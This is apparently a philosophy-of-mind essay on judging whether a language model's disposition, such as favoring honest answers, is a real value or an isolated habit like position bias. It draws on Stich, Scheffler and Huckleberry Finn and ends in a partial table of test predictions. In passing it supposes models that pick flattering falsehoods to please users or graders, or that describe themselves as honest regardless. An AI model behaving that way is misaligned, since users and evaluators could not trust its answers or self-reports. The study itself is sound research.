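# How to tell whether an AI model's disposition is integrated with its beliefs, judgments and self-descriptions, as a genuine value would be

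## What it means for a value to be integrated or isolated

A disposition is integrated to the extent that it connects in content with an agent's beliefs, inferences, evaluations, explanations and self-descriptions. It is isolated if it affects behavior but has few or no such connections. Philosophers of mind have used a narrower version of this idea to distinguish beliefs from the hidden states that help produce them. The idea can also be used to ask whether a language model values something or merely has a habit.

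Suppose researchers give a model a long series of questions, each with two candidate replies, one accurate but unwelcome and the other pleasant but false. The model almost always picks the accurate reply. These choices alone don't show that the model values honesty. The accurate replies might have contained more numbers, and the model might tend to pick replies with numbers in them. If a person valued honesty, we would also expect her to think less of a colleague who misled a client and to feel bad about her own lies. If asked why she had told an awkward truth, she would mention honesty, and she would usually be right. The model may have counterparts to all of these responses, or to none of them.

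### Dispositions, preferences and values

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Philosophers call the conditions the stimulus condition and the response the manifestation. *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) gives the example of Tom, who is disposed to pick up his children after school. He has this disposition even at midnight, although it manifests only at 2 p.m. on a weekday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the simplest analysis, in which an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case.

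Two of the standard trouble cases in the same entry bear on models. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material will not break when struck, because the packing masks its fragility. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but if a man who hates styrofoam tears it apart whenever he hears it struck, his interference mimics fragility. Likewise, a model with a real tendency toward honest answers may give dishonest ones because it has been instructed to play a swindler. A model without that tendency may give honest answers because the honest option always came second and the model tends to pick the second option. Some philosophers would instead include the interference in the stimulus condition. On either description, counting a model's choices does not identify the disposition behind them until someone states the conditions.

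A preference is a comparative evaluation in which an agent ranks one thing above another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), whether a woman prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or carve a sculpture. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. His proposal was very influential, though economists have largely not adopted it. By his definition, a model prefers whatever it regularly picks, but if a preference is a comparative evaluation, those picks leave open whether the model ranks the options at all.

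Strict preference is asymmetric, which means that an agent who prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A. A model that always picks the second of two replies will pick A over B when A comes second, and B over A when B comes second. This pattern violates asymmetry if we treat it as a preference between the replies, but not if we treat it as a preference for the second position. Consistent choices are therefore weak evidence about what, if anything, the model evaluates.

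Valuing something means treating it as worth caring about in choice, judgment, deliberation and, on many accounts, emotion, so merely wanting or choosing it is not enough. In Jahn and Beck's example, someone who values her romantic partnership will compromise her career for it, feel her partner's successes and setbacks, and give her partner's needs special weight in her decisions. She may sometimes fall short, for instance by forgetting a birthday, but if most of this pattern is missing, or an entire part of it such as the emotional one, her claim to value the partnership is in doubt. A favorable opinion is not enough either. As Kubala (2017) points out in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, a person can judge the Icelandic sagas valuable without being invested in them.

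### Functional role and holism

The usual argument for why connections matter so much comes from functionalism, the doctrine that what makes a mental state the kind it is is its functional role, meaning its pattern of causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses pain as a deliberately simple example. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and, unless some stronger desire intervenes, wincing or moaning. On this view, whatever plays this role in a creature is pain in that creature. The definition doesn't require any particular material, so Martians made of silicon could also be in pain.

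The philosopher David Lewis, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's, showed how to state such definitions without circularity. Write down the generalizations about pain, replace each mental word with a variable, and assert that something fits:

There are states x, y, z and w such that bodily injury tends to cause x, and x tends to cause y, z and w, as well as wincing or moaning.

The sentence now contains no mental vocabulary, and it defines all four states at once by their places in the pattern. A parallel definition of valuing honesty would have to include more than honest choices. It would also have to include recognizing that someone has lied, the disapproval that tends to follow, and the weight the agent gives honesty when deciding what to do.

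Holism is the view that an attitude's relations to the agent's other attitudes partly determine which attitude it is. Much of the motivation for this view comes from the example of Gene, who believes that it is going to rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. His belief leads to a particular behavior only in combination with his other attitudes.

This shows only that a belief does not predict behavior on its own. To reach holism, we need a further, functionalist step: concluding that the surrounding attitudes help to make Gene's state a belief about rain. Holism also leaves open how many relations are enough. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a similar point about language agents, systems that use a language model to act on beliefs and plans stored as text. Functionalism does not settle whether these systems have beliefs and desires until someone specifies the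 relevant role. Functionalists who require only certain behavioral and cognitive dispositions will tend to say that they do. A psychofunctionalist, who takes the roles from scientific psychology, may deny this because the systems' internal workings differ so much from ours.

### Stich on beliefs and the states beneath them

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gave a much more exact account of isolation. He wanted to explain why people readily call some psychological states beliefs but not others that help cause beliefs. He called the latter subdoxastic states.

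His leading example is grammar. After seeing a few grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, even people with no formal training can sort new ones very consistently, but they cannot say how they do it. Presumably some mechanism stores information about the grammar of their language, and this information helps produce the belief that a given sentence is grammatical. Yet few of us would say that ordinary speakers believe the rules of grammar that are stored this way.

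Stich traced this reluctance to two features of beliefs that the grammar-storing states lack. People can ordinarily become conscious of their beliefs and report them. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous," meaning that almost any belief can help to produce almost any other, given suitable further beliefs.

To see the contrast, suppose you believe that if some grammatical rule r holds, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Suppose also that r is among the rules your language processing stores. You will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. The stored rule helps you understand sentences, but it does not combine with your belief about Chomsky. If you instead believed r, even wrongly, you would probably draw the conclusion.

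Stich doubted, in his footnotes, that speakers store rules in this form. His doubt matters for linguistics, but it doesn't affect the example, which only illustrates the difference between storing a piece of information and believing it.

Isolation here is a matter of degree. The grammar-storing states do lead to some beliefs, such as beliefs about what another person has just said. But Stich claims that they lead to only a narrow range of beliefs, and that only a narrow range of beliefs can lead to them. The same is true of the states that register tiny differences between the images on your two retinas and so help you to see depth. If a trustworthy friend with a measuring instrument told you that a certain dot was displaced on your left retina, you could come to believe it, but her telling you could not put you in the state that your visual system uses. That state leads to beliefs about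 apparent depth and little else, while you could use the belief in reasoning about almost anything.

A third example is closer to liking and valuing. The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly reported that she looked more attractive in the retouched photograph, but they could not say why, and generally could not identify any difference between the two. On Stich's analysis, the men believe that she looks more attractive, but the state that records the size of her pupils is not a belief. A judgment can therefore be an ordinary, well-connected belief even when the state that produced it is isolated.

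The philosopher Gilbert Harman came close to calling the isolated states a peculiar sort of belief. He held that perception is inference from the stimulation of the senses, and that there is some reason to say that perceivers believe whatever they use as data for inference. Stich accepted that inference can involve subdoxastic states, but saw no reason to call them beliefs. He thought the dispute was more than verbal, because if the old boundary separates states that work differently, using "belief" for both kinds just forces psychologists to invent a new word for the old class. One could reply the same way to a proposal to call every stable tendency of a model a value.

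A more serious challenge concerns which of Stich's two features makes a state a belief. In a post also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, about his 2019 book, Declan Smithies argues that conscious access alone does. He imagines someone who is disposed to judge that r, and who believes that if r then Chomsky is mistaken, but who is not disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. This person seems irrational, and Smithies infers that she believes r despite its isolation. He then imagines someone who is disposed to draw the conclusion but not to judge that r. He thinks this person does not believe r, even though r is integrated with her beliefs.

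Malmgren, in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, replies that these cases are badly under-described. Something may be blocking an integrated state from having its normal effects. She makes the same point about patients with Capgras delusion, who think that an impostor has replaced their spouse but don't connect this with their other beliefs. Their condition very plausibly involves an impairment of normal functions. If so, the missing inferences don't show that the state lacks integration.

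If Smithies is right, even a fully integrated model would have no beliefs unless it also had conscious judgments, and there is no agreed test for conscious judgments in a machine. Malmgren's reply also matters in practice, because a developer might train a model never to claim values of its own. The model's silence about honesty would then be poor evidence that its disposition toward honesty is isolated.

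### From beliefs to values

Stich wrote only about beliefs, and extending his distinction to values needs some care because values do not enter inference as beliefs do. The belief that r can serve as a premise, whereas caring about honesty makes certain facts count for or against things. Suppose a woman who values honesty learns that a charity inflates its figures. This one new belief leads her to think worse of the charity, reconsider her donation and perhaps warn a friend. The nearest counterpart to inferential promiscuity is this tendency of the value to affect what she thinks and does on almost any question in which honesty is at stake.

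The model that picks accurate replies might agree, when asked, that a certain sales technique deceives customers. If its disposition works as a value would, the deception should count against the technique both when the model judges a salesman who uses it and when it advises a shop on whether to adopt it. If the disposition affects only the model's choice between replies, it resembles the stored rule of grammar.

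A model may have both an honest disposition and pro-honesty opinions without the two being connected, as integration requires. It might condemn the salesman because its training text contains many condemnations of deceit, while something unrelated leads it to pick accurate replies. Stich describes a similar case, in which a linguist stores rule r, as all speakers do, and also believes r as a matter of theory. Only the belief allows her to draw conclusions about Chomsky.

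Integration, as defined at the outset, is also broader than Stich's inferential kind because it includes explanations and self-descriptions, which he would have placed under access. An explanation is the reason a model gives for a particular choice, and a self-description is its report of its own general tendencies or values. Stich noticed that assenting to something and reporting that one believes it are different abilities, since toddlers can often do only the first. Similarly, a model might consistently condemn lying but describe its own tendencies badly.

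### Honesty, length and position

Three dispositions will serve as recurring examples. The first is the tendency to favor honest answers. The second is position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of where it appears, regardless of its content. Researchers can expose position bias with an order swap, in which they ask the same question with the options reversed. The third, an intermediate case, is the tendency to favor longer answers.

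What a disposition favors doesn't guarantee that it is integrated or isolated. Honesty seems likely to be integrated, since so much ordinary thought about blame, trust and promises involves it. But a model's honest choices might depend on some feature of wording unconnected to anything the model writes about lying. A preference for whichever answer comes second seems likely to be isolated, because it is hard to see what a model would have to believe for the order to matter. Yet a reader convinced that editors save the best answer for last would have a reason to favor the last answer, and her habit would disappear if she learned that the order was random.

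A preference for long answers is the hard case because two explanations are plausible. The model may treat length as a sign of thoroughness, which it considers good for the reader. If so, it values thoroughness rather than length, so it should stop preferring the longer answer when the extra paragraphs only repeat earlier ones, and it should fault short answers for what they omit. Or the model may favor length as such and pick the padded answer even after correctly identifying the padding. It might still cite thoroughness as its reason for each choice, much as Hess's subjects might have praised the girl's smile.

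### The language model as a subject

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes two stages in building a language model. Developers first train the model to predict text, then adjust it to produce text that is in some sense desirable, often by rewarding outputs that human raters favor. The second stage is a form of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on selected examples. It can instill dispositions that nobody intended. If raters tended to reward long answers, the model would learn to produce them, whatever the raters' reasons were.

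A value can connect with a model's beliefs only if something in the model deserves to be called a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) warns against assuming this too quickly. A model that correctly names the capital of France may store the information in its internal states without those states being knowledge, and even in minds that have beliefs, not every representation is one. This is close to Stich's distinction, applied to machines. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, find that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and that the more capable a model is, the better an inferred belief generally predicts its outputs. This result concerns which descriptions help predict outputs. It makes it reasonable to look for beliefs in capable models, but does not show whether any particular disposition connects with them.

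Testing also depends on how people use a model. Unlike fine-tuning, a prompt (the text that a user or developer supplies) can change a model's behavior without changing the model itself. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can influence the answer, but it may not include everything else that influenced it.

Finally, a prompt or further training can lead a model to enact a persona, a character with its own pattern of speech, judgment and choice. A model told to play a scrupulous judge may choose honestly, condemn liars and describe itself as truthful, then stop doing all of this when the next prompt asks it to play a con man. The honesty would be well integrated within the judge persona, but that would not settle whether the model has it across other prompts.

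## Whether valuing consists in integration or is only shown by it

On the constitutive reading of the link between integration and valuing, integration is part of what valuing is, so an agent whose disposition is isolated does not value the thing in question. On the evidential reading, integration is only a sign of valuing, and it can be missing or misleading. A good enough set of tests could establish that a language model values honesty if the constitutive reading is right, but could only show that this is more likely if the evidential reading is right.

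### The argument for integration

Both readings begin from the observation that valuing involves several kinds of response. The most influential account along these lines is Samuel Scheffler's. He holds that valuing something for its own sake involves at least four elements:

1. believing that it is good, valuable or worthy;
2. being susceptible to various emotions about it, depending on the context;
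3. being disposed to experience those emotions as merited;
4. being disposed to count certain facts about it as reasons for action when deliberating.

Kubala illustrates the four elements with opera. Someone who values going to the opera believes that operagoing is valuable. She may be ecstatic at the finale of Wagner's *Götterdämmerung* and disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance. She considers these emotions appropriate, and isn't embarrassed that the third act made her sad. She also gives opera some priority when deciding what to do.

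Elizabeth Anderson defends a related view, which Adrian Piper discusses and amends in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. For Anderson, valuing a person or thing takes more than a favorable emotional response. Distinct standards must also govern how the agent perceives, feels about, deliberates about, desires and acts toward it. Parents who love their children feel proud when the children achieve something, but they also feel alarmed when the children are in danger and are disposed to rescue them. Piper concludes that parents who feel the pride but respond to the danger with indifference or mild regret do not value their children at all. She adds that the responses involved in valuing must be consistent with one another, in a way that depends on the kind of valuing, such as love, respect or admiration.

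We can turn this into an argument for integration:

1. Valuing something means treating it as worth caring about, which takes more than responding favorably to it on some occasions.
2. An agent treats something as worth caring about only if she responds to it in several ways, for instance in emotion, deliberation and action.
3. These responses must fit together, so that an agent who is glad when the thing does well is also concerned when it is under threat.
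4. An isolated disposition affects behavior but brings few or no such responses with it.
5. Therefore, an agent who has only an isolated disposition toward something does not value it.

The example of the proud but unalarmed parents supports the second and third premises. Their pride is real and may be very reliable, but it doesn't amount to love, because it comes without the other responses that love would bring. A model that always picks the accurate reply but treats deception as irrelevant whenever it gives advice would be in a similar position.

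The argument does not show whether integration is sufficient for valuing, since its conclusion only excludes isolated dispositions. It also does not settle which of the two readings is correct. A defender of the evidential reading can agree that these parents do not love their children, but say that the missing alarm is only evidence of this. The parents' pride may always have been about their own reputation. Scheffler's wording does not settle the matter either. As Jahn and Beck point out, he writes that valuing "involves" the four elements, which could mean that they make up valuing or that they typically accompany it.

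### Barak and the two accounts of valuing

Jahn and Beck distinguish two accounts of valuing. On the surface account, to value something is to have, to a sufficient degree, the dispositions characteristic of valuing it. On the layer account, to value something is to have a mental state that represents it as valuable. Layer theorists can still say that this state usually causes the characteristic dispositions, which makes them effects of valuing and evidence for it.

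Michael Smith identifies valuing something with believing it valuable, and David Lewis identified it with desiring to desire it. Both proposals fit the layer account if we think of beliefs and desires as representations inside the agent.

The two accounts lead to different conclusions about the case of Barak, who is in a partnership with Abby. At first he works hard to resolve tensions between them, shares in her successes and disappointments, and takes her needs seriously when he makes decisions. Everyone should agree that he values the partnership at this stage. Surface theorists say so because he has the dispositions, and layer theorists because the dispositions are good evidence of the underlying state.

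Then Barak struggles at work, loses touch with close friends and has health problems. He begins to forget what Abby needs and sometimes lacks the strength to work through an argument. He tells her that he still values their partnership. Layer theorists will probably believe him, since he says so sincerely and still has some of the dispositions. The case is unclear for surface theorists, because it depends on how many of the dispositions valuing requires and how strong they must be.

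Finally, Barak becomes severely depressed. He now has almost none of the characteristic dispositions, but if asked, he would still sincerely say that he values the partnership. On the surface account he does not value it, but on the layer account he may well, because his sincere assertion is evidence that the relevant mental state has survived.

One might object that depression has only masked Barak's dispositions, as packing material masks the fragility of a glass. This would be natural to say if a drug cured his depression and all the old responses came back. Jahn and Beck reply that Barak has lost the disposition to give Abby's needs special weight, though he may still have the disposition to give them special weight when not depressed. They take the first disposition to be the one that matters for valuing, but admit that surface theorists could disagree. They also note that the example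 doesn't depend on a clinical illness, since life might have worn Barak down instead.

This reply leaves a gap in the surface account, because much now depends on how we choose the stimulus conditions. The model that is honest until a prompt tells it to play a swindler raises the same problem. Surface theorists cannot tell us whether it values honesty until they say whether valuing honesty requires being honest under every prompt or only when no prompt interferes.

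Jahn and Beck do not try to decide between the accounts. They compare the dispute with an older one about belief, which concerns cases like that of a teacher who readily says that boys and girls can be equally good at math but consistently overestimates her male students and underestimates her female ones. Dispositionalists about belief, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, say that she partly believes in equality and partly doesn't. Representationalists, such as Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, can say that she has two stored beliefs, one guiding what she says and the other how she treats her students.

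According to Jahn and Beck, representationalists want the concept of belief to explain behavior by its inner causes. Dispositionalists want it to capture how people will act when it matters, and to discourage people from excusing their conduct by citing what they say they believe. The concept of valuing could serve either purpose. The surface account is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to rely on a model's honesty, whereas a researcher trying to repair a dishonest model needs to know what causes the dishonesty.

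### What a test on a model would prove

Suppose a model does well on every test of honesty. It picks the accurate reply whichever order the options come in, faults the salesman who deceives his customers, advises a shop not to use his technique, cites honesty as its reason and describes itself as honest. On the surface account, if these dispositions are enough, the model values honesty and there is nothing more to find out. The main remaining doubt is about the emotional dispositions, which a later section discusses.

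On the layer account, the same results are only evidence that the model has a state representing honesty as valuable. The more likely the results would be without such a state, the weaker the evidence. Suppose 95 percent of models that value honesty would condemn the salesman, but so would 90 percent of models that don't, because both kinds learned from text full of such condemnations. The model's condemnation would multiply the odds that it values honesty by 95/90, or about 1.06. A response found in 60 percent of models that value honesty and 10 percent of those that don't would multiply the odds by six. Layer theorists should therefore look for connections that imitating human text would not produce.

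A model would resemble Barak in his depression if it said that it valued honesty but further training had led it to pick flattering falsehoods almost every time. Surface theorists would deny that it values honesty. Layer theorists could disagree, but they would have less evidence than they have in Barak's case. Some philosophers treat a person's sincere assertion that she believes something as sufficient evidence that she does. But developers can train a model to describe itself as honest, so we would first need some reason to think that its self-description reflects an underlying state.

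Evidence from inside the model could also matter more to layer theorists than to surface theorists. Suppose researchers find an internal state that reliably distinguishes honest replies from dishonest ones. For surface theorists, the finding bears on valuing only if it helps predict what the model will do. For layer theorists, it is more directly relevant, but it still doesn't show that the model values honesty. A state can represent a reply as honest without representing honesty as valuable, just as a skilled liar can keep track of which of her statements are true.

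The surface account roughly corresponds to the constitutive reading and the layer account to the evidential one, but this needs two qualifications.

The surface account, as stated, requires only that an agent have enough of the right dispositions. They need not be connected, so a model could satisfy the account even if its honest choices were unrelated to its favorable opinions of honesty. To make integration part of valuing, surface theorists would need to add something like Piper's demand that the responses be consistent, and probably also a requirement that they change together.

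Layer theorists may be functionalists about the underlying state. If so, they will say that a state represents honesty as valuable partly because of its relations to other states. Some integration would then be part of valuing on the layer account too. Jahn and Beck observe that functionalists usually mean relations within the mind, which may be remote from behavior. This is why Barak could still have the state after the conduct stopped.

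### Interpretationism

Interpretationists, of whom Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are the best known, hold instead that a system has whatever beliefs, desires and other attitudes best explain its behavior as rational. What the system is like inside doesn't matter directly. On this view, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views that would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. An interpreter therefore has to attribute beliefs and desires together, because neither explains an action without the other.

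The answer depends on what counts as a good explanation. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, propose roughly that attitudes explain a system's behavior well if the explanation they give is simple enough and predicts accurately enough across a wide range of possible circumstances. We could say that a falling apple wants to reach the ground, but gravity is at least as simple an explanation and better predicts what apples do in other circumstances. We could explain someone's purchase of coffee through her cellular biology, but this would be vastly more complicated than saying that she wanted coffee, without enough extra accuracy to make up for it.

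By this standard, integration matters because the more connections a disposition has, the more an attribution of valuing can explain. If a model always picks the second answer, the rule "it picks the second answer" predicts its choices perfectly. Adding that the model values second answers, or believes that later answers are better, makes the explanation longer and may make it worse, since the model may keep its habit even after learning that the order is random. But suppose a single concern for honesty predicts a model's choices, its advice to the shop, its judgment of the salesman and its response to new evidence of deceit. Without attributing that concern, we would need a separate rule for each.

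Lederman and Mahowald apply interpretationism to language models, using the example of a model's ability to invent names for real people. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts under the new name. GPT-4 described one "Marion Starlight," who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though probably nobody used it for him in the training text. This is a problem for the view that language models merely pass on human meanings, as a library or a photocopier does. A simpler explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre, which would also predict how it answers further questions about Marion Starlight.

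Lederman and Mahowald assume that models can do such tasks reliably, and leave systematic testing to others. They conclude only that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They say that settling the matter will take a "holistic case" based on a wide array of behavior. An intention about a name is also much less than a value, since they think even rabbits and spiders have intentions.

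Goldstein and Levinstein are more hesitant in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. In favor, they cite coding agents, which break a large task into parts, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as having beliefs about the code and a desire to meet the user's specification. Against this, they note that the user supplies the agent's goals, that each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and that current training methods may produce competing tendencies with no clear order among them.

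Their most serious worry is that a small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's behavior. They suggest two replies. The first is that each session may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that the agent playing chess today has no interest in the poetry the model would have written yesterday. This raises the question of whether a value belongs to the model or only to a persona, which a later section discusses. The second reply is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different outputs, and the model may not always say what it believes.

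The second reply shows how interpretationists could test whether a model holds a particular value or a rival one that would explain the same behavior. A model that wants to please the user and a model that values honesty will behave alike whenever the user welcomes the truth. They should behave differently when the user doesn't want the accurate reply, as in the series of questions described earlier. But a model that still answers accurately might have learned to please the people who graded its answers, who preferred accuracy. Researchers would need cases in which honesty displeases the graders as well as the user.

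Goldstein and Levinstein think the question may be easier for representationalists, who can examine a model's internal states far more completely than anyone can examine a brain. But instability is a problem for them too, because it is hard to say that an internal state plays the role of a belief if it does not reliably guide behavior from one prompt to the next.

Interpretationists therefore have their own version of the constitutive reading. On their view, to have an attitude is to fit a pattern that the attitude explains well, and integration is a large part of that pattern. No single connection is essential, because an explanation can be good despite an exception. This flexibility matters because there are convincing cases of people who seem to value things without some of the expected connections.

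### Rafael and the football

Kubala argues that a person can value something without believing it valuable. His main example is Rafael, who thinks that professional sports are a waste of time, that athletes earn too much for the good they do, and that fans create rivalries that sometimes turn violent. While living in Munich during the 2008 European Cup, Rafael gets caught up in the excitement. He watches matches in pubs, learns about the German players and discusses football with friends. He is frustrated when Spain scores in the final and disappointed when Germany loses, and he thinks both emotions are fitting. He meets all of Scheffler's conditions except the first, because he still does not judge that football is valuable.

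Rafael may not have noticed yet what has happened to him. Suppose someone points it out and asks whether following football is worthwhile, and he still says no. He may value the excitement of the tournament, which he does think valuable, and not football itself. We can check by seeing whether he keeps watching after the tournament ends. If he does, and still cares who wins, he probably values football itself.

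In his other example, Kubala imagines being excited to see a trashy television show, watching it regularly and being upset if the network canceled it, while being unable to name anything valuable about it. Other shows might be more relaxing, but he wants this one. The example is meant to show that he doesn't value the show merely as a means of relaxation, since he would feel its loss even if he had a better way to relax.

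A defender of Scheffler can reply that Rafael must implicitly believe that football is valuable. Kubala answers that our only grounds for attributing this belief to Rafael would be his emotions and motivations. Scheffler's first condition, the belief, would then add nothing to the other three.

Kubala's argument is open to objection because he stipulates that valuing means meeting the last three conditions, and then shows that someone can meet them without the first. A defender of Scheffler could accept everything he says about Rafael and decline to call it valuing. Many readers may also think the television case describes someone who just enjoys a show a great deal. The football case is harder to dismiss because Rafael's concern for the sport shapes what he learns, feels and does, and he sees nothing wrong with this. If we deny that this is valuing solely because he won't endorse a general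 statement about worth, we give that refusal more weight than most of his conduct.

Rafael is therefore a counterexample only to a strict version of the criterion, on which every kind of connection is necessary. He does not count against integration as such, because his concern for football is well connected apart from the missing judgment. Similarly, a model's denial that something is important is one piece of evidence among others. A model that gave heavy weight to avoiding deception in its choices and advice, but denied that honesty was especially important, might be like Rafael.

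### Huckleberry Finn

A harder case comes from an episode in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, because Huck's considered moral judgment opposes what he does. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, describes the episode and its influence on philosophers. Huck, a white boy, is drifting down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim wrongs Jim's owner, and his conscience torments him until he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two armed slave hunters stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he feels bad, believes he has done wrong and blames his upbringing.

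Huck's disposition to protect Jim does badly on a simple test of integration. His moral beliefs oppose it, he regrets acting on it, and he explains it as a failure of nerve. Yet many readers think Huck couldn't turn Jim in because he cares about him. Jonathan Bennett reads the episode as Huck's sympathy for Jim overcoming a bad morality. Nomy Arpaly goes further, arguing that Huck has come to see Jim as a person during their travels, although he has never consciously drawn that conclusion. She considers his concern for Jim deep, unlike his racism.

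Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, offer an account of integration that fits this reading. They hold that praise and blame for an action depend on how well the beliefs and desires behind it are integrated into the agent's whole personality. They reject the common view that people are accountable only for actions that come from a "real self," which philosophers typically identify with reflective reason or with desires about one's own desires. On their account, beliefs and desires are better integrated the deeper they are and the less they conflict with the agent's other deep states. If Huck's conscious opinion about slavery is shallow, its conflict with his concern for Jim does little to make that concern less integrated.

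Arpaly and Schroeder wrote about praise and blame, so applying their account to valuing takes an extra step. The step seems reasonable, since an account of what an action reveals about a person can help us decide what she cares about. But it requires a way to measure how deep a state is. A good measure is how much of the agent's thought and conduct depends on the state, including in situations unlike the one where we first noticed it. It would be circular to call a state deep because we had already decided that it reflects what the agent values.

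By this measure, Clarke gives good reasons to doubt that Huck's racism is shallow. In the same episode, Jim says he hopes to free his wife and children, with the help of an abolitionist if necessary. Huck thinks less of him for this and sympathizes with the stranger who owns the children. Huck never doubts that slavery is acceptable, and afterward he shows no particular concern for the other enslaved people he meets.

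Clarke's strongest evidence comes from the last part of the novel, which literary scholars call "the evasion." Jim is captive in a cabin, and Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him. Tom wants the escape to resemble a romantic adventure story, so they leave Jim there for three weeks. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food, which damages his teeth, and fill the cabin with spiders, snakes and rats. Huck raises practical objections to Tom's schemes but shows no concern about the harm to Jim. Huck concludes that Jim is "white inside" only near the end, when Jim gives up a chance of escape to stay near the wounded Tom. Clarke takes this to mean that Huck has made an exception for one man while keeping his general view of black people.

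Clarke suggests that Huck may have lied to the slave hunters because he had unconsciously concluded only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than enslaved people usually received. This less flattering explanation would account for the lie just as well as Arpaly's reading, on which Huck unconsciously recognized that Jim was a person. Clarke admits that Arpaly's reading can be squared with the text, for instance if Huck's insight emerges very slowly or he loses sight of it, but thinks his own explanation fits the rest of the novel better.

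This is a serious problem for the usual reading of Huck, but it helps the case for integration. Clarke asks what else would be true of Huck if he really saw Jim as a person, and then checks. We would expect Huck to refuse to torment Jim and to think differently about Jim's children, but he does neither. Clarke uses these missing connections as evidence about which attitude lies behind Huck's action. The same method could separate a model that values honesty from one that has merely learned to avoid certain kinds of falsehood.

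The reverse of Huck's case shows how judgments and actions can agree without any value behind them. Rudy-Hiller's *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* draws on Chandra Sripada's account of caring. On that account, someone who cares about something desires it for its own sake, is committed to keeping that desire alive if it fades, tends to judge the thing favorably, and responds emotionally to how it fares. Someone who has kept a kosher diet since childhood might suddenly realize that its rules mean nothing to her, and that socialization alone explains why she followed them so reliably. Borrowing a phrase from Allan Gibbard, Rudy-Hiller describes such people as being in the grip of a norm that they have not accepted.

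Rudy-Hiller also imagines a Huck who overcomes his resistance and turns Jim in, following a judgment that reflects nothing he cares about. This Huck still seems blameworthy. If so, a person may deserve blame for an action that doesn't express any of her values, and Arpaly and Schroeder's question about blame is separate from ours about valuing. We should therefore be careful about inferring what an agent values from our reactions to what it does.

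### The version that survives

Rafael's case shows that the criterion cannot require a belief that the thing is valuable. If Arpaly is right about Huck, it cannot treat an agent's moral judgments or self-descriptions as decisive either. Clarke's reading doesn't make them decisive, since he too thinks that an attitude Huck never expressed led him to protect Jim. On the criterion that remains, a disposition is a better candidate for a value the more widely it connects with what the agent believes, judges, feels and does, and the less it conflicts with the agent's other deep attitudes. The connections must also fit the proposed value better than a rival, such as the excitement of a tournament or the approval of a user.

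Even this weaker criterion is controversial as an account of what valuing consists in. Interpretationists can accept it, as can surface theorists who require the characteristic dispositions to cohere. Layer theorists will reject it if they think Barak still values his partnership, unless they count the internal relations of his surviving state as enough integration.

Tests of models should use the evidential version, which does not depend on settling that dispute. Extensive integration is evidence of valuing, and the evidence is stronger the less easily the same connections could have arisen without it. Isolation is evidence against valuing, provided that nothing is blocking the disposition's usual effects. If position bias affected a model's choices and nothing else, that would be strong evidence that it is not a value, whatever one thinks about Barak.

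## Stating the disposition and removing effects of answer order

Choices alone don't show which disposition produced them, so a test of integration begins by describing the disposition and listing what it predicts. The next step is to swap the order of the answers, so that we don't mistake a habit of picking by position for a preference about content.

### Writing down the predictions

A useful description of a disposition names the feature the model favors and the conditions under which it favors it. A description of honesty might say that the model favors the more accurate of two answers when it can tell which one that is, even if the user would rather hear the other.

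We need the condition that the model can tell which answer is correct, because a wrong choice may only show ignorance. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates judgment biases, in which an irrelevant feature changes the verdict, from judgment errors, in which the judge misjudges quality because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly. A judge that prefers an answer giving the square root of 36 as 7 may have made an error rather than favored falsehood. Researchers can avoid this confusion by using facts that the model gets right when asked about them directly.

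For length and position, we also have to say what attitude might lie behind the tendency, such as a concern to inform the reader or a belief that later answers tend to be better. We need some such hypothesis to know which connections to look for, even though the belief about later answers may seem far-fetched.

Researchers should write all this down before testing, because a hypothesis is easy to rescue once the results are in. Suppose a researcher hopes to find that a model cares about thoroughness, and the model picks an answer padded with repetition. She could say that repetition helps readers remember. If she had already written that padding should not attract the model, the result would count against her hypothesis.

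| Disposition and possible attitude | Kind of response | Prediction if integrated | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Favors honest answers** because honesty matters | Choices | Picks the accurate answer in either position, even when it is unwelcome | Picks the false answer when it is more pleasant |
| | Inferences | Trusts a charity's other claims less after learning that it inflates its figures | Relies on those claims as much as before |
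| | Judgments of others | Faults a salesman who deceives customers, even if nobody complains | Faults him only if the customers complain |
| | Explanations | Cites accuracy when accuracy decided the choice | Cites accuracy just as often when the answers are equally accurate |
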